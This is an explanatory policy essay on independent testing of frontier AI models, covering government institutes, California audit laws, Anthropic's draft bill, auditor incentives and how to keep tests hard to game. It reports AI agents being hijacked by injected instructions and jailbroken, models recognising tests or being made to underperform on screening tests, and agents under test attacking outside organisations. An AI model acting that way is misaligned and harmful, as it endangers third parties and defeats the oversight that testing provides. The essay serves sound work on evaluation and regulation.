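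A broad reading of the exclusion would give companies a reason to keep a dangerous model in-house, since officials might have no power to test it until it went on sale.

### Government institutes that test by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models before release when developers agree. Both bodies design their own tests and take no fee from the developer. But no British or American federal law seems to require a company to submit a model, so a company that dislikes the terms can refuse or offer less access.

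The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

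The Center's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models is a good example of what it used to publish. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and others that the Center had built privately with universities and federal agencies. In one group of tests, AI agents worked on simulated tasks while testers tried to slip them malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on the American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

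DeepSeek had no opportunity to game these tests, because its models' parameters are public and the Center didn't need the company's permission or help. But the Center had an interest in the outcome, since it belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI and had ordered evaluations of Chinese models. A gap between 94% and 8% is hard to produce just by choosing the tests, but smaller differences in the same evaluation deserve more caution. The results also came four months after R1-0528 was released, and nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

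### California's auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers whether they are competent and independent. The organizations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

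Earlier versions of the bill would have created a commission to write safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed the commission and its standards and made clear that audits are voluntary.

A company may still want an audit, because SB 813 makes audits relevant, though not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm from AI. This gives the company a reason to look for an auditor with undemanding methods. The agency can suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest or misrepresentation, but outsiders would struggle to spot a lenient auditor. Auditors must report every year on their methods and changes in their funding, but they don't have to report how any model performed.

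AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry them out, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them for prosecution. An early version of the bill, as summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

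SB 53 originally required the largest developers to undergo independent audits from 2030, but its author dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, which starts in 2028.

California may now follow, since the Governor's November recommendations include compulsory testing. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. A compulsory test against state standards would stop a company from skipping the audit or relying on an auditor's easier criteria, but the company might still be able to choose its auditor.

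### Evaluators whom the developer pays

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would require developers to use outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. The bill would let a developer pay its evaluator if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

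After a bad result, the department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim notes that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer. Anthropic's spokesperson told AFP that the bill lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft limits that power to extreme cases and sets a heavy burden of proof.

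Critics worry more about who the evaluators would be. The draft doesn't require evaluators to be licensed, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would require evaluators to be licensed.

Banning fees that depend on results stops a developer from paying more for a good report, but an evaluator also has to think about next year's contract. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a developer that normally renews the contract with a probability of 90%. The expected number of further years is

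0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

which is worth $18 million. If a critical report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, the expected number falls to 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5, worth $10 million. The report costs the evaluator $8 million in expected income, although every fee is fixed in advance.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, provides experimental evidence from another field that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories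 then polluted less. Rechecking might work less well for AI, because a judgement about a model is harder to recheck than a pollution reading. But assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund would be just as easy, and neither SB 813 nor the reported terms of Anthropic's draft provides for it.

### What makes a test hard to prepare for

An independent test is of little use if the developer already knows the questions. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, announced a programme that will grade models on data that developers can't get elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But the questions are hard to keep secret if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send them there and the developer can record them.

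Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 secret questions and draws 500 at random for each test. The developer records the first 500 and trains the next model on them. About 125 questions in the second test will be repeats. If the new model answers every repeat and 60% of the other questions correctly, it scores (125 + 0.6 × 375) / 500 = 70% instead of 60%. The evaluator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, by getting an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the questions, or by never using a question twice.

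New tasks avoid the problem but cost more, because experts have to write and check them for each round. They also make it harder to compare one year's models with the next year's. An evaluator could use mostly new tasks along with a small set of old ones that it runs only on its own machines.

Evaluators need a version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals can hide its abilities. They also need the normal version, to test how easily a user could get past the safeguards. A developer that supplies only the normal version can make a dangerous model look incapable without misreporting anything.

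Testing a model before release can prevent harm, and testing again afterwards can show whether the developer submitted the same model it sells. If the submitted and released versions each answer 2,000 questions and get about 70% right, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. A gap of 5 points would be strong evidence that the versions differ. People noticed the gap between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick only because both went through the same voting on LMArena. Developers may have good reasons to change a model between the two tests, but they should have to explain the changes.

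Evaluators should keep their questions secret, but they have less reason to hide their methods. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026 without disclosing the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Publishing some details of a hacking test could help attackers, but if outsiders don't know the pass mark or the number of attempts, they can't tell whether officials lowered the standard for a company they favour.

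### Staff, access and accidents

Thorough testing takes more people than a tiny agency is likely to have. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. If each evaluation occupied five specialists for two months, testing every model once would take 150 person-months a year, the full-time work of more than 12 people. That doesn't include writing new tasks or retesting models after release. Understaffing also gives developers more influence, because overworked testers are more likely to accept their tools and results.

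Outside evaluators may also get lower scores from a model than its developer can, because they usually have less time and computation and don't know which prompts and tools work best. If high scores bring extra duties, the developer benefits from this without doing anything wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Anthropic's June framework, which would give evaluators the developer's most capable models, an unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to their questions. Requiring the developer to disclose its own best score would help, because the evaluator could then investigate any large gap between the two results.

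Even full access doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise tests, since an unfamiliar task can still look artificial.

The tests can be dangerous too. During testing, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Both companies have large security teams, whereas a small evaluator testing the hacking ability of a model without safeguards would have fewer people to contain the same risk. Thieves would also have another place to steal the model from. SB 813 lets the agency consider lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend an auditor. Keeping the model on the developer's servers reduces the risk of theft but lets the developer see the test questions.

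### Objections about delay and secrecy

BSA argued that it was premature for California to create its own system for verification organisations. The objection has some force because evaluators still lack agreed standards. In 2024 Anthropic also thought that nobody knew the right standards, but it proposed building a trial system and learning from it. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory outside testing and comparing powerful models to aircraft, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's voluntary system could serve as such a trial, but its results may be misleading if only companies that expect to do well take part.

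Compulsory testing could also delay releases, which is expensive when competitors bring out new models every few weeks. Evaluators can shorten the delay by starting during training and using automated tests. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would instead assess a company and its models periodically. This causes less delay, but if assessments are six months apart, a model released just after one could be in use for almost that long before anyone outside the company tests it.

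Companies also fear that evaluators will leak trade secrets. Under SB 813, auditors can redact secrets from their reports if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information but generally let them publish anything else, including criticism of the developer. That is reasonable, except that the framework's examples of confidential information include a model's size and cost. Outsiders need those figures to check whether a developer has counted its training compute correctly. An evaluator could find a serious undercount and be unable to publish the numbers that prove it. The law could solve this by requiring evaluators to send compute figures to the regulator in confidence.

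### Deciding whom to test

Laws and proposals for independent testing still rely on compute thresholds to decide which models or companies to cover. The Commission can investigate systemic risks only in models above 10^25 FLOP or ones it has designated, but it can check whether any general-purpose model complies with the Act's ordinary duties, including those just below the line. Illinois will require audits only of companies with a model above 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue. Amodei wants compulsory tests for models above "a threshold of compute", and Anthropic's framework combines its 10^25 FLOP threshold with one for company size.

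The voluntary systems don't need a threshold, but a company with something to hide can decline to be tested. If California made testing compulsory, it would need a threshold to avoid testing every small developer's models.

A capability trigger still requires a quick first measure to decide which models need full testing. The White House's voluntary framework is meant to cover models that reach a set level on classified hacking benchmarks, so someone has to test a model before knowing whether the framework covers it. A short automated test could serve as the first step, but developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on it.

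Regulators could make thresholds harder to game by also testing a few randomly chosen models below them. If ten models were trained with between a third of the threshold compute and the full amount, and officials tested two of them each year, a developer that stayed just below the threshold would face a one-in-five chance of a full evaluation each year. Officials would also learn how dangerous such models are, which would help them set the threshold well. For this to work, developers would have to tell the regulator about models just below the threshold, which the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require.
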